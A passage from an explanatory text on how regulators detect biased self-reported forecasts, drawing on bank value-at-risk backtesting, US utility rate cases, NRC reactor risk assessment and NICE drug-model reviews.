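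Banks also forecast the risk of their trading, usually as value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a bigger loss is called an exception. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, so its expected number of exceptions stays the same.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The overall average of 0.54 suggests no bias only because it combines these periods.

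The crisis hit every bank, so the researchers compared banks within the same quarter and also compared each bank with its own average. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions in that quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to underreporting risk by about 20%. The effect was stronger for banks with large trading operations and for banks whose share price had recently fallen, which makes new capital expensive to raise.

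Alternatively, the banks with the worst models may also have lost the most capital in the crisis. Begley and colleagues consider this unlikely because large banks update their models often. Still, their evidence of motive is less direct than the German evidence, which includes two banks' forecasts for the same borrower.

### Raising the penalty automatically

In the cases so far, finding the bias took a study, but in banking a firm's forecasting record can change its costs without one. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has banks backtest their value-at-risk by comparing it with their actual trading results every day. The number of exceptions (days when the loss exceeded the value-at-risk) over about 250 trading days determines a multiplier. The bank's capital requirement for trading risk is roughly its own modelled figure times that multiplier.

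Begley and colleagues describe the older schedule, which applied to the banks they studied. The current Basel framework uses lower multipliers because it applies them to a different measure, expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Supervisors still count exceptions against value-at-risk.

| Exceptions in a year | Zone | Older multiplier | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
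| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Suppose a bank honestly estimates its expected shortfall at €200m. With four exceptions or fewer, it needs 1.50 × €200m = €300m of capital. If it understates all its risk figures by 20%, it reports €160m and needs only €240m. But if daily results follow a normal distribution, its losses will then exceed its reported value-at-risk on about 3.1% of days, or roughly eight times a year. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 1.88 and the requirement to €301m, which eliminates the saving.

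However, the penalty comes only after exceptions accumulate. The bank holds too little capital in the meantime, and the formula doesn't penalize it for that period. A bank that is short of capital may benefit from the delay, since it can raise money later, when investors are more willing. The penalty is also capped, so a bank that understates its figures by 30% needs only €280m even at the highest multiplier, although the supervisor may then stop it from using its model.

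Assuming that each day is independent, an honest bank has about an 11% probability of having at least five exceptions in a year by chance and being penalized under the schedule. The bank that shades by 20% has about a 10% probability of having four or fewer and avoiding a penalty.

Begley and colleagues also used the steps in the schedule to test motive. A bank that expects to stay in the green zone has a stronger reason to avoid further exceptions than one that already expects to be in the yellow zone, because entering the yellow zone brings more supervision and a higher multiplier. Banks on the green side averaged 0.28 exceptions in the following quarter, compared with 2.38 for banks on the yellow side. However, the yellow group contains only 24 observations, and several recent exceptions may be a sign of a bad model as well as a weaker deterrent.

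Under the multiplier, the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more capital against trading risk in 2025, as Global Trading reported in *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. Exceptions at US banks had just reached their highest level since 2021, in a quarter when new US tariffs shook the markets. The exception count does not adjust for shocks that affect all banks.

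Basel also limits how much a bank's models can reduce its required capital, whatever the bank's record. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. If the formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Countries are phasing the floor in at different speeds. The floor applies to the total, so a bank well above it can still gain by understating one type of risk. A bank at the floor gains nothing by understating risk further, but it also can't lower its requirement with an accurate model that shows its assets are safer than the floor implies.

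### Where track records mislead

Backtesting works as well as it does because a trading desk produces about 250 outcomes a year. A utility that files a plan every two years needs a decade to produce five forecasts, and AI developers have an even shorter history. If honest errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, five misses in a row in the profitable direction would happen by chance one time in 32. Avista's four forecasts to 2014 were not independent, because they overlapped and the same weak years spoiled all of them. Likewise, 12 utilities in one recession provide much less evidence than 12 in separate periods.

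A firm with a bad record may reply that it has new managers or a new model. In the Berkeley study, utilities that fundamentally changed their methods had larger errors before the change, which suggests that they were trying to improve, but the study found no evidence that the changes reduced later errors. A new model may correct honest mistakes, but it doesn't remove the firm's motive to shade its forecasts. The regulator can keep the old average as its starting point and treat it as less certain until it can compare the new forecasts with outcomes.

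Some firms can make their forecasts come true. A network company that forecasts costs of £110m when £100m would be enough can make its record look perfect by spending the whole £110m. A low forecast error is better evidence of honesty when the outcome is outside the firm's control, as customers' demand largely is. Banks have some discretion even when a borrower defaults. Behn and colleagues cite evidence that banks have delayed recognising loan losses, which makes their earlier forecasts look more accurate.

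Using the record to set the next target can also discourage firms from improving. Suppose a company has an allowance of £100m a year and could cut its annual costs to £90m through a one-off reorganisation costing £15m. If the regulator lowered the allowance to £90m after one year, the company would keep only £10m of savings, £5m less than the reorganisation cost, so it would not reorganise. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good performance tightens the target, which never loosens again. If the regulator waited three years, the company would gain £15m after paying for the reorganisation and would go ahead. Customers would then wait three years for lower prices, which they would not get at all under a yearly reset.

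## What evidence a forecast needs before it counts

A regulator that has few past forecasts to compare with outcomes can still examine the support for a new one. In US rate cases the utility bears the burden of proof, so an unsupported forecast should get no weight, however plausible it looks. Commissions have sometimes accepted forecasts with very little support, and courts have sent some of those decisions back to them.

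### The forecast for two Illinois villages

In 1976, Central Illinois Light Company asked the federal energy regulator to let it charge the villages of Chatham and Riverton 68% more for wholesale electricity. It based the request on forecasts for a future test year, July 1976 to June 1977. The hearing took place in May 1978, after the test year had ended, so everybody could compare the forecasts with the results.

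The main dispute was over the villages' demand when the company's whole system was busiest, which determined their share of the cost of power stations. The company had forecast that this demand would grow by 15.9%, but it grew by 7.05%. Some of the monthly figures were also impossible. For May 1977, the company predicted that Chatham would use 5,376 kilowatts at the system's peak, but that Chatham's highest demand at any time would be 3,000 kilowatts.

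The regulator, now called the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), accepted the forecast because the villages had not shown that the company's method was unreasonable. The villages appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. A court in this position reviews the agency's decision rather than making its own forecast. It asks whether the record contains substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the agency's conclusion, and whether the agency explained how the evidence led to its decision.

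Judge McGowan (1981), in *Villages of Chatham and Riverton, Illinois, Petitioners, v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, held that FERC should have placed the burden of proof on the company. The company could have met that burden by explaining how it reached the forecast or by showing that it matched the results, but it did neither. Its witness called the estimates "the best available". Its lawyers cited the company's judgement and its knowledge of the villages, but pointed to nothing in the record. The company had surveyed its fifty largest industrial customers but had never asked the villages about their demand, and McGowan wrote that this "lack of curiosity" could not work in its favour.

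The court told FERC to reconsider and explain its decision, but did not rule that the forecast was wrong. It left FERC to judge the company's suggestion that the impossible peaks came from a mismatch between billing months and calendar months.

In the same ruling, the court upheld two other estimates that had also proved wrong. The company had forecast $3.4 million of revenue from selling power to other utilities, which it subtracts from the costs its customers pay, and it received almost $10 million in 1977. That error favoured the company, but it had also underestimated its fuel costs, which came to $84.4 million instead of the forecast $53.4 million. Using the actual figures for both would have raised net costs by about $24 million, so the villages would not have gained from the correction. The other estimate was a corporate tax rate of 48%, the legal rate when the company filed. The rate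 fell to 46% only after the test year, and the court thought it reasonable to have assumed that the law would stay the same.

The court also accepted FERC's finding that the company did not have too much generating capacity. Its reserve of 20.2% was barely above the 15–20% that FERC usually recommended, and the villages had conceded the point.

### From a guess to a recorded cost

McGowan drew on three earlier decisions about forecasts that proved wrong. In *Public Service Co. v. FERC* (1978), a utility had forecast that it would buy $15 million of power, but it bought none and sold more than $2 million. FERC replaced the forecast with the actual result, and the court agreed. In *Indiana Municipal Electric Association v. FERC* (1980), a forecast of power sales was less than half the actual figure. FERC kept the forecast because it had a logical basis and the utility had evidence that the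 actual figure partly reflected events unlikely to happen again. The court agreed with FERC in this case too.

The utility's forecast in *Indiana and Michigan Municipal Distributors Association v. FERC* (1981) stood because the utility had sensibly extended comparable data. The customers' only evidence against the forecast was that it had turned out to be wrong. An error in a forecast is therefore not enough to reject it if the utility has shown that its reasoning was sound at the time.

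State commissions give more weight to changes that are already fixed. Missouri-American Water Company's *Motion to Establish Future Test Year* (2017) quotes a 2010 Missouri order about Lake Region Water & Sewer, in which the commission listed a new labour contract among the changes that justify adjusting past figures. The decisions suggest the following order for these kinds of support, though no official scale ranks them.

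| Support for the forecast | What the authority does with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A bare guess, which a witness calls "reasonable" | Gives it no weight | Chatham and Riverton, 1981 |
| An executive's judgement | Gives it no weight unless the record shows the data and reasoning | Chatham and Riverton, 1981 |
| A trend | May accept it if the past data are comparable | Indiana and Michigan Municipal Distributors, 1981 |
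| A documented method, such as a statistical model | May accept it, even after a miss, if it was reasonable when made | Indiana Municipal Electric Association, 1980 |
| A signed contract | Adjusts past figures to include it | Lake Region, 2010 |
| A recorded cost | Starts from it, and may use it to replace a forecast | Public Service Co., 1978 |

Forecasts based on judgement can look more solid than they are. In *Future Test Years*, a paper for the National Regulatory Research Institute, which serves the state commissions, Costello (2013) writes that utilities often take their forecasts of running costs from internal budgets. He notes that some analysts regard such budgets as "wish lists". Managers may also draw up each department's budget separately, so that the maintenance budget assumes one level of sales and the fuel budget another.

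A model deserves more weight than a judgement only if outsiders can test it. Costello wants utilities to file the data, the statistical method, the assumptions and evidence of how well the model would have predicted past years. They should also connect the forecast to at least three years of actual figures, so that opponents can see where it departs from them. Even then, a utility can run several versions and file the one it likes best. For example, if it files a curve that predicts slower sales growth than a straight line, opponents may find it hard to prove that the straight line is better.

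### A contract with a sister company

A contract is good evidence of demand when the buyer would lose money by ordering too much. That reasoning fails if the buyer and seller have the same owner and the buyer can pass the cost on to its customers.

In 2016, Spire STL Pipeline invited gas shippers to reserve space on a pipeline of about 65 miles that it planned to build in the St Louis area, but none committed. The company then signed a contract with Spire Missouri, a gas utility owned by the same parent, for 87.5% of the pipeline's capacity. Everyone involved agreed that demand for gas in the area was flat. FERC still approved the pipeline in 2018. It treated the contract as sufficient proof of need and declined to examine the utility's reasons for signing it.

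The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, challenged the approval. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. FERC* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington cancelled it, holding that FERC had acted arbitrarily. FERC had relied on a single contract between affiliates, even though demand was flat and it had not found that the new pipeline would save money. The contract was genuine evidence that Spire Missouri had agreed to pay, but not that its customers needed the gas. The court did not say that contracts between affiliates are worthless.

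The pipeline had been operating since 2019 by the time of the ruling, and Spire Missouri warned that closing it could leave homes without heat in winter. FERC issued temporary permission in September 2021, the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in 2022, and FERC granted a new permanent approval that December. The pipeline never closed. The ruling made FERC examine the evidence more closely, but by then FERC was deciding whether to keep an existing pipeline open, not whether to allow a new one.

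### Adjusting past figures

The "known and measurable" standard allows changes to a historical test year only if they are nearly certain and documented.

Suppose a utility has a payroll of $100 million a year, and a 3% pay rise takes effect with five months of the test year left. The recorded payroll is $101.25 million, because the books contain only five months of the rise. The commission can count the rise for all 12 months and allow $103 million. If the utility expects another 3% rise after its next negotiation, the commission leaves that out. It also smooths unusual items, such as repair costs after an exceptional storm.

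The Missouri commission refused to include forecasts of transmission costs and property taxes in a Kansas City Power & Light case. According to Missouri-American Water Company, the commission found the estimates unreliable and objected that the utility had submitted them too late. The commission also doubted its legal power to use them, but a state appeals court ruled in 2016 that forecasts of future costs are among the facts a commission may consider.

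Many commissions prefer adjusted past figures because they can audit them. Costello points out that a utility risks a severe penalty for falsifying its recorded costs but none for an inaccurate forecast. He quotes a 2004 order in which Utah's commission complained that projections are hard to analyse, that the company controls the critical information and that customers bear more of the risk. Iowa's utilities board concluded in the same year that a future test year would make rate cases more expensive without necessarily making rates more accurate.

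Small errors can also have a large effect on profits. In Costello's example, a utility's profits are 20% of its costs. If it overstates its costs by 3%, its profits rise by 15%, which would raise a 10% return on equity to 11.5%. A 3% overstatement could easily pass as an ordinary difference of opinion.

The paper is not a neutral test of the two methods. State commissioners sat on the institute's board, and Costello does not measure whether adjusted past figures turned out closer to actual costs than forecasts did. He also concedes that adjustments can be selective. A utility may add the cost of a new plant because the plant is nearly finished, but leave out the plant's expected savings because they are harder to measure. Rates then rise too far, even though every figure in the adjustment is accurate.

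### The utilities' reply

Utilities say that rates based on past figures are too low when costs are rising. In an example from Costello, each year the price of labour and materials rises by 3%, the utility uses 1% more of them and its sales grow by 2%, so the cost of each unit sold rises by about 2%. If new rates take effect two years after the start of the test year, the unit cost could be about 4% above the figure used to set the rates. For the same volume of sales, a utility with costs of $100 million and revenue of $120 million in the test year would then make a profit of about $16 million instead of $20 million.

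Costello replies that rising costs alone do not justify using forecasts, because rates based on a biased forecast could overpay the utility by as much as rates based on old figures underpay it. A utility whose profits fall can file another rate case, and the wait between cases gives it a reason to control its costs. Many commissions also let utilities recover particular costs between cases through separate charges. He adds that utilities did not ask for future test years in the 1950s and 1960s, when falling costs let them earn more than their authorised returns.

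Both sides made these arguments in Missouri in 2017. In June, Missouri-American Water Company asked for a test year running from June 2018 to May 2019, the first year of its new rates. The company expected to invest $492.6 million between its previous rate case and the end of that year. It said water use per customer was falling by about 2% a year and that it had collected $69.4 million less than its authorised revenue between 2007 and 2016.

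In July, nine opponents, including five cities and the state's consumer advocate, filed *Response to Motion to Establish Future Test Year and Test Year Recommendation* (Midwest Energy Consumers' Group, 2017) and attached Costello's paper. They objected that customers would pay for "phantom plant", meaning pipes and equipment that the company had not built and might never build. The company warned in its own investment plan that its projects could change at any time.

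This objection is more serious if the company falls behind its construction schedule. The company proposed to charge for its average amount of plant over the year. If plant grew steadily from $1,000 million to $1,120 million, rates would reflect $1,060 million throughout. Customers would pay for $60 million of unbuilt plant at the start, but by the end they would be using $60 million of plant that was not in their rates, so the two would roughly balance. If the company built nothing, customers would pay for the missing $60 million all year.

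The opponents had a stronger point about running costs. The company's president had testified that these were only slightly above their 2010 level, yet the company wanted to raise most of them by 2.1% for inflation. This undermines the inflation adjustment, but not the main reasons the company gave for its request, which were falling water use and the cost of new pipes.

The opponents also listed six Missouri utilities that received less than they requested, and called this proof that utilities cannot forecast even a few months ahead. One of them, GMO, asked for $59.3 million and settled for $3.0 million. As with Michigan's rate requests, the gap also reflects settlements and disputes over returns, so it does not measure forecasting error.

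The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Order Regarding Test Year* (2017) did not choose between the two kinds of test year, because only the company had submitted testimony and the commission said it had too little evidence to decide. The commission told the parties to start with actual figures for 2016 and update them to December 2017. They could then propose further adjustments based on forecasts, which their opponents could contest. The company had supported this compromise, under which it had to defend each forecast separately.

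It asked again in June 2020, according to the Missouri Public Service Commission's docket entry for the *Motion to Establish Future Test Year* (2020). An undated review by the MOST Policy Initiative, a Missouri nonprofit, found that the commission had not approved a future test year despite several requests. Since July 2026, state law has let water companies request one.

### Who finds the weak points

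A burden of proof protects customers only if somebody notices that the utility has not met it. In the Illinois case, the villages did not point out the impossible peaks until they asked FERC for a rehearing, and FERC let that request lapse without answering it.

Fremeth and Holburn linked better-informed regulators to fewer rate increases and more rate cuts in a study of 190 investor-owned electric utilities in 48 states from 1980 to 2000, with 3,642 yearly observations. In any year, a utility had about a 24% chance of a rate increase and a 5% chance of a cut. The researchers could not directly observe what regulators knew, so they used commissioners' years in office, the size of the commission's staff and rulings by other agencies as stand-ins. They controlled for changes in interest rates, fuel costs and investment.

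Commissioners had served 3.9 years on average. Where that average was 2.8 years higher, the estimated chance of a rate increase was 2.3 percentage points lower and the chance of a cut was 1.9 points higher, a large difference given that the usual chance of a cut was 5%. Commissions with more staff relative to population were also more likely to cut rates, but the study found no clear effect on increases. For utilities with nuclear plants, a recent penalty from the nuclear safety regulator reduced the chance of an increase by about 5 points.

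A state-funded consumer advocate reduced the chance of a rate increase by about 10 percentage points but had no clear effect on rate cuts. Fremeth and Holburn explain that an advocate can examine the evidence a utility files for an increase, but has much less evidence to use when rates are already too high and the utility files nothing.

These results concern how often rates changed, not how accurate the forecasts were. Experienced commissioners may have been better at finding shaded figures, or they may have been stricter. It seems less likely that they had grown closer to consumer groups. If they had, experience should have led to more rate cuts where industrial customers, the best-organised consumers, were strongest, but it made less difference there. The researchers suggest that experienced commissioners and industrial customers can partly replace each other, because both know enough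 about a utility's costs to recognise when it is earning too much.

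## Testing the assumptions and sensitivity analyses

A regulator who knows an industry well may spot an inflated repair bill, but a forecasting model can have hundreds of inputs, and small biases in several of them are hard to see. Suppose a firm calculates its costs by multiplying ten inputs, such as the length of its pipes, the share that will leak and the hours each repair takes. If every input is 2% too high, the result is about 22% too high (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). Honest errors partly cancel out, so if each input misses by about 2% in a random direction, the result typically misses by only about 6%.

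A detailed model is useful because it shows where a forecast comes from and lets opponents test each part. But detail is not evidence of accuracy, since each added input gives the firm another chance to choose a favourable figure.

### Running the firm's model

The regulator first needs the working model, with its formulas and data, because a printout of inputs and results doesn't show where somebody typed a number over a formula. The regulator then runs the model unchanged to see whether it reproduces the base case, the central forecast that the firm submitted. If it doesn't, the firm may have filed results from another version or adjusted them by hand. Reproducing the base case confirms that the inputs produce that forecast, but not that the inputs are right.

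Running the model on past data is a harder test. The regulator can give the model only the information available at the end of 2020 and compare its predictions for 2021 to 2025 with what happened. A good match proves little if the firm adjusted the model until it fitted those years. If the predictions are wrong, the regulator can run the model again with the actual weather and economic growth to see whether the error came from the inputs, in which case it will disappear, or from the formulas, in which case it will remain.

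The regulator can then run a sensitivity analysis, recalculating the forecast with different values for the disputed inputs to show how much the result depends on them. Firms usually submit their own sensitivity analysis, but changing only one input at a time can make a weak case look strong.

Suppose a company wants permission to build an undersea cable to import cheaper electricity. It forecasts that the cable will carry 10m megawatt-hours a year, that each will save customers £13, and that the cable will cost them £100m a year. The regulator will approve the cable if the savings exceed the cost. The company changes each input by 10%, one at a time, and reports that customers always gain at least £17m a year.

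| Case | Electricity carried | Saving per megawatt-hour | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10m | £13.00 | £100m | £30m |
| Less electricity | 9m | £13.00 | £100m | £17m |
| Smaller saving | 10m | £11.70 | £100m | £17m |
| Higher cost | 10m | £13.00 | £110m | £20m |
| All three | 9m | £11.70 | £110m | −£4.7m |

With all three changes together, customers lose money and the regulator should refuse permission. Errors of only 8.6% in each input would eliminate the benefit.

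The company could reply that the combined case is unlikely, because three independent outcomes with a 10% chance each would occur together only one time in 1,000. This reply is reasonable if the errors are due to chance, but weak if the regulator suspects shading, because the same company chose all three figures and had the same reason to shade each one. The inputs may also share a cause. A recession at home, for example, would reduce both the demand for electricity and its price, so the cable would carry less and save less on each unit.

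Almost any project fails if the regulator sets every input to its worst value. When testing inputs together, it is fairer for the regulator to replace each disputed input with the best-supported alternative, whether that raises or lowers the result.

The last test is to find the break-even value, at which the decision changes. If the other inputs stay the same, the cable stops paying for itself when it carries less than about 7.7m megawatt-hours a year. The company may expect 10m and its opponents 8.5m, but they don't need to agree on a figure if both accept that it will be above 7.7m. The regulator can also find break-even values for two inputs at once. If the cable carries only 8.5m megawatt-hours a year, each megawatt-hour must save customers at least £11.76 for the cable to pay for itself, which is less than 10% below the company's figure.

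### Shading the range

A firm that expects these tests can skew the range in its favour, as well as the central forecast. The cable company varied every input by 10%, but it may know much more about construction costs than about electricity prices in another country. If similar cables have carried up to 25% less electricity than forecast, the test should include a volume of 7.5m megawatt-hours. At that volume, customers lose £2.5m a year even if the other two inputs are right.

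A range around a biased forecast can also exclude what the company really expects. If the company's own planners expect 8.5m megawatt-hours but it submits 10m, a range of 10% either way runs from 9m to 11m. The company could also use a lopsided range, such as 9.5m to 12m, to make its central forecast look cautious. Or it could run 20 tests on inputs that barely affect the forecast and leave out the important one.

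A company can also make a project look less risky by assuming that its inputs vary independently, without changing any forecast or range. Instead of testing a few separate cases, it may run thousands of simulations in which every input varies at random, and report how often the project loses money. Suppose that each of the cable's three inputs has a standard deviation of 10%. The chance of a loss is about 8% if the inputs vary independently, but nearly 20% if bad outcomes always occur together.

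A regulator can choose the ranges for a sensitivity analysis itself, preferably from past errors in similar forecasts. It can also ask the firm to justify each assumption about which inputs move together. Without a record of past errors, the width of a range is a matter of judgement, and the firm's judgement about its own uncertainty deserves no more trust than its central forecast.

### Estimating the risk of a reactor accident

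Nuclear licensing relies on forecasts that the regulator can hardly check against outcomes. A probabilistic risk assessment models how an accident could start, which equipment and people would have to fail for it to become severe, and how often each sequence would occur. Adding up these frequencies gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's core. The large early release frequency covers accidents that release radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

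A reactor with a true core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year has about a 0.4% chance of core damage over 40 years. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the chance is about 4%. In both cases the reactor will probably never have such an accident, so a clean record is very weak evidence about which estimate is right. Records of pump and valve failures can test parts of the model, but not the total frequency it estimates.

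The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how it judges these models in Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). Qualified reviewers compare the plant's model with a standard from two engineering societies and record its strengths and weaknesses. The NRC's staff can then focus on the model's key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns instead of reviewing the whole model in depth. The staff may look more deeply at new designs and unusual methods.

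Relying on peer review saves the NRC a lot of work but makes it dependent on the reviewers. Reactor owners' groups and other industry organisations developed the review process and have carried it out for years. Their members know the subject, but they share an interest in having regulators accept the kind of models they review. The 2020 revision extended the role of peer review. An NRC official told the agency's advisory committee that a key element of the revision was a framework for using peer reviews to adopt newly developed methods.

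Meeting a standard also doesn't guarantee an unbiased answer. German supervisors approved the banks' default models, but the banks' estimates were too low where those estimates determined capital requirements. A peer reviewer can confirm that a nuclear plant used an accepted method to estimate operator errors, but the plant may have chosen the most favourable of several accepted methods.

### Limits on added risk

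The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, applies when the owner of a conventional, water-cooled reactor wants to change the terms on which the NRC licensed it, for example by testing some valves less often. The owner has to justify its methods and data, then compare the risk that the change would add with the guide's limits, which are set per reactor per year.

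| Added core damage frequency | Added large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for early release |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Does not normally consider it |

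The NRC calls the limits approximate and reviews a request more closely as the result approaches one of them. An owner who reports an increase of 0.95 in a million can expect more questions than one who reports 0.1 in a million. A sharp limit would reward owners for adjusting a result just enough to get below it. Approximate limits also let an owner whose result is slightly too high argue that the model omits some of the benefits or treats some risks too cautiously.

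An owner could also try to avoid the limits by splitting one large change into small ones. Ten changes that each add 0.9 in a million would all fall into the lowest category, although together they add 9 in a million. The NRC wants its decisions to account for the cumulative effect of such changes.

An owner who bundles changes together could offset a real increase in risk with a doubtful reduction elsewhere. The NRC says owners should not offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The frequency of a rare event is harder to check, so without this rule an owner could claim a large reduction in risk from such events with little chance of being contradicted.

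### Three kinds of uncertainty

The NRC distinguishes between uncertainty about a model's inputs (such as how often a pump fails to start), its structure and what it leaves out. Plant owners represent each uncertain input with a range of possible values and their probabilities, and the NRC compares the average result with its limits.

The average can be wrong if the model treats related inputs as independent. Suppose that a change to a plant creates a new route to core damage. It starts with an event expected once in 125 years and requires two identical pumps to fail. Each pump's chance of failure is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability, so the average is 1%. Multiplying the averages gives

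1/125 × 1% × 1% = 0.8 in a million per year,

which is below the lowest limit. But the pumps are the same model, so if one has the high failure rate, the other does too. The average chance that both fail is half of (0.1%)² plus half of (1.9%)², or 0.0181%. Multiplied by 1/125, this gives 1.4 in a million, which is above the limit. The NRC therefore expects owners to use the same value for every component that shares an input, or to show that doing so would not affect the decision.

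The NRC requires a sensitivity analysis for structural uncertainty, which arises where experts disagree about how to model something, such as human error. The owner must identify the alternative assumptions that would push the result towards rejection, then test them or explain why they don't apply to the plant. The result should generally stay within the limits. If it doesn't, the owner can offer extra safeguards or closer monitoring.

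This is much better than letting the owner test whichever assumptions it likes, but the owner is still the one who searches for alternatives, and the NRC does not expect an exhaustive search. Under the engineering standard, an alternative is reasonable only if the technical community broadly accepts it and its basis is at least as sound as that of the owner's assumption. That rule prevents opponents from demanding endless tests, but it can also exclude a new concern that only a few specialists have raised, even if they later prove right.

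Omissions are the hardest uncertainty to deal with, because nobody can easily measure a risk that the model leaves out. Some models do not cover earthquakes or periods when the reactor is shut down, and an owner can then extend the model or show that the missing risks are too small to matter. No method exists for modelling some other risks. The NRC gives the example of how well a plant's operating organisation performs. Analysts cannot yet build this explicitly into the calculation, so the owners of a well-managed plant and a badly managed one could submit similar figures.

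### Protection that does not depend on the estimate

Because of these gaps, a low risk estimate is not enough for approval. An owner must also show that the change follows current regulations, keeps sufficient safety margins and preserves defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. The NRC's layers are a robust plant, systems that prevent core damage, a containment structure that holds in radioactive material, and emergency plans for people nearby.

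Suppose a nuclear plant's owner calculates that the cooling systems are so reliable that the containment hardly matters. Relaxing the containment standards would add almost no risk if the calculation is right, but if it is wrong, the containment may be what protects the public. The NRC accepts risk estimates as support for the claim that the layers of protection remain balanced, but the owner also needs conventional engineering arguments.

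A safety margin works in a similar way within a single layer. If a vessel can withstand 150 units of pressure and the safety rules allow only 100, the margin is 50 units. A lower estimate of how often the pressure will rise doesn't change that margin, so it protects against errors in the estimated accident frequency. However, the owner or its supplier often calculates what the vessel can withstand, and they can bias that calculation too.

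Margins are also expensive, and they may add little safety where the risk is already low. Since 1995, the NRC's policy has been to use probabilistic risk assessment to remove unnecessary caution from its rules. Regulatory Guide 1.174 acknowledges that, in theory, the NRC could allow larger increases in risk and still protect the public adequately. The NRC chose the stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Owners whose estimates are already conservative can fairly object that the margins count caution twice. But a regulator that removed the margins whenever the estimate was low would give owners a much stronger incentive to understate the risk.

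After the NRC approves a change, it expects owners to monitor the affected equipment. Accidents are too rare to observe, so owners track equipment failures, which are common enough to count. If a plant tests its valves less often, for example, their failure rate may reveal a problem long before an accident does.

### The new licensing rule

A newer set of rules, 10 CFR Part 53, gives risk estimates a larger role in licensing new reactors. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March that the NRC had finished the rules more than a year before the legal deadline. They took effect on April 29, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Part 53 as an optional route alongside the two older ones, suited to designs that are not cooled by ordinary water.

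Applicants under Part 53 must do a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination. *Analysis requirements*, in the eCFR (the government's online copy of federal regulations), requires them to update the analysis at least every five years. They use the results to choose which accidents to analyse and to decide which equipment matters most for safety. A low risk estimate may therefore justify less demanding treatment of some equipment.

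Part 53 keeps some protections that don't depend on the estimate. For a set of design-basis accidents, the applicant must assume that each accident happens and that only equipment classed as safety-related is available. It must then show, using cautious assumptions, that radiation doses around the plant stay within the 25 rem limit. For other accidents, it may not rely solely on one design feature, human action or operating programme.

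The eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* also requires risk measures that meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC, but it sets no numerical limit. In August 2026, the NRC published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, and invited comments until September 21. Until the NRC finalizes the guide, an applicant has more room to argue for a lenient objective as well as a low risk estimate.

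The models are also harder to check for new designs, which have little operating history from which to estimate failure rates. That same month, the NRC reissued its guide to judging risk models for reactors without water cooling, but only for trial use. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) argues that a risk measure alone cannot provide the "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" that US law requires, but that it can contribute to that finding alongside other requirements, such as radiation dose limits for workers and the public.

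### Re-running a drug company's model

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on whether the health service should pay for new drugs, relies more on outsiders to run the company's model. The company submits a working model of the drug's costs and benefits, and an external assessment group, often from a university, checks it, corrects errors and re-runs it with the assumptions the group finds most plausible. A NICE committee then decides which assumptions to accept.

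The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in poorer health that counts as equally valuable. Suppose a drug adds £40,000 to the cost of treating each patient. The company's model predicts a gain of 2 QALYs, so the drug costs £20,000 per QALY. But the trial lasted only two years, and patients gained 0.5 QALYs in that time. The other 1.5 come from the company's assumption about how long the benefit will last.

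If the assessment group expects only half of that later benefit, the total gain falls to 1.25 QALYs and the cost rises to £32,000 per QALY. A committee willing to pay up to £30,000 per QALY would accept the company's figure and reject the group's. The break-even gain is 1.33 QALYs, which requires about 56% of the later benefit the company predicts. The committee can then focus on whether patients are likely to get at least that much, instead of debating every input.

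The group reviewing the model can find a wrong formula or an optimistic assumption by re-running it, but not a trial that the company never disclosed. The group usually relies on the company's trial data, so any errors in the data also affect its results. It also can't observe benefits that no patient has yet lived long enough to receive.

This kind of review also takes skilled people and time, so regulators ration it. The NRC, for example, accepts a simple calculation when a risk is far below its limits. It also warns that an owner who doesn't use the standard way to show that a model is acceptable may face a broader review or a lower priority. A regulator with few modellers can likewise find the break-even values first, then spend its time on the inputs that could plausibly cross them.

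## Replacing the firm's forecast with the regulator's own

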